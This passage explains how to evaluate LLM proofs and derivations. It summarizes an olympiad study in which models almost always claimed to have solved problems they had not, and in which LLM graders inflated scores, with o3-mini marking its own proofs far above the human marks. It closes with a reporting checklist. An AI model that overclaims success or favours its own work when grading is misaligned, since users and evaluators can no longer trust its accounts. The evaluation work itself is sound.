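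In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave this and the other five problems to eleven reasoning models, four times each. Two experts independently marked every solution out of 7 against a scheme that allowed partial credit. On the problem about $k$, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

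The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest total, 12.6 out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8 and 10.3, and the other seven models scored 2 or less. A statistical test separated the top four from most of the others but did not establish a ranking within either group. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and many extended a pattern from small cases without proof.

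These scores are now out of date. OpenAI has since published solutions to open problems, with Lean proofs. The comparison was imperfect even in 2025, because three of the top four models came out after the problems were public, and the graders could sometimes tell which model had written a solution.

The study's results on grading are still useful. Petrov and colleagues also had three models grade the proofs, giving the models the marking scheme and a correct solution.

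| Marked by | Solutions by DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ | o1-pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.0 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 17.1 |

When o3-mini graded the proofs, it scored QwQ above DeepSeek-R1, although human graders had given DeepSeek-R1 ten times QwQ's score. It also gave its own proofs a total of 19.5, compared with 0.9 from the human graders. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. Proof grading excludes guessed answers only if the grader requires a sound argument, so a developer's olympiad score means little unless the developer says who graded the proofs.

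Markers also need rules for answers that differ from the reference solution. PHYRD's markers accept any valid derivation, but not a correct formula alone when the question asks for its derivation. If an answer disagrees with the reference solution, they check both against the question before counting an error against the model. One question asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N. The markers accepted either reading if the answer stated which one it used and applied it throughout.

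### What a credible report states

Anyone who publishes a rate of bad derivations should state:

- what counts as an error, including the treatment of repaired errors and unsupported claims
- both numbers in the fraction, and whether the total includes all traces or only those with correct answers
- how they chose the questions, and whether another model's failures influenced the choice
- the answer format and the chance of guessing right
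- the number of attempts per question, with the result for a single attempt
- who or what graded the traces, whether the grader saw the reference answer, and how often it was wrong on a sample that people had labelled
- a confidence interval that allows for several traces from the same question
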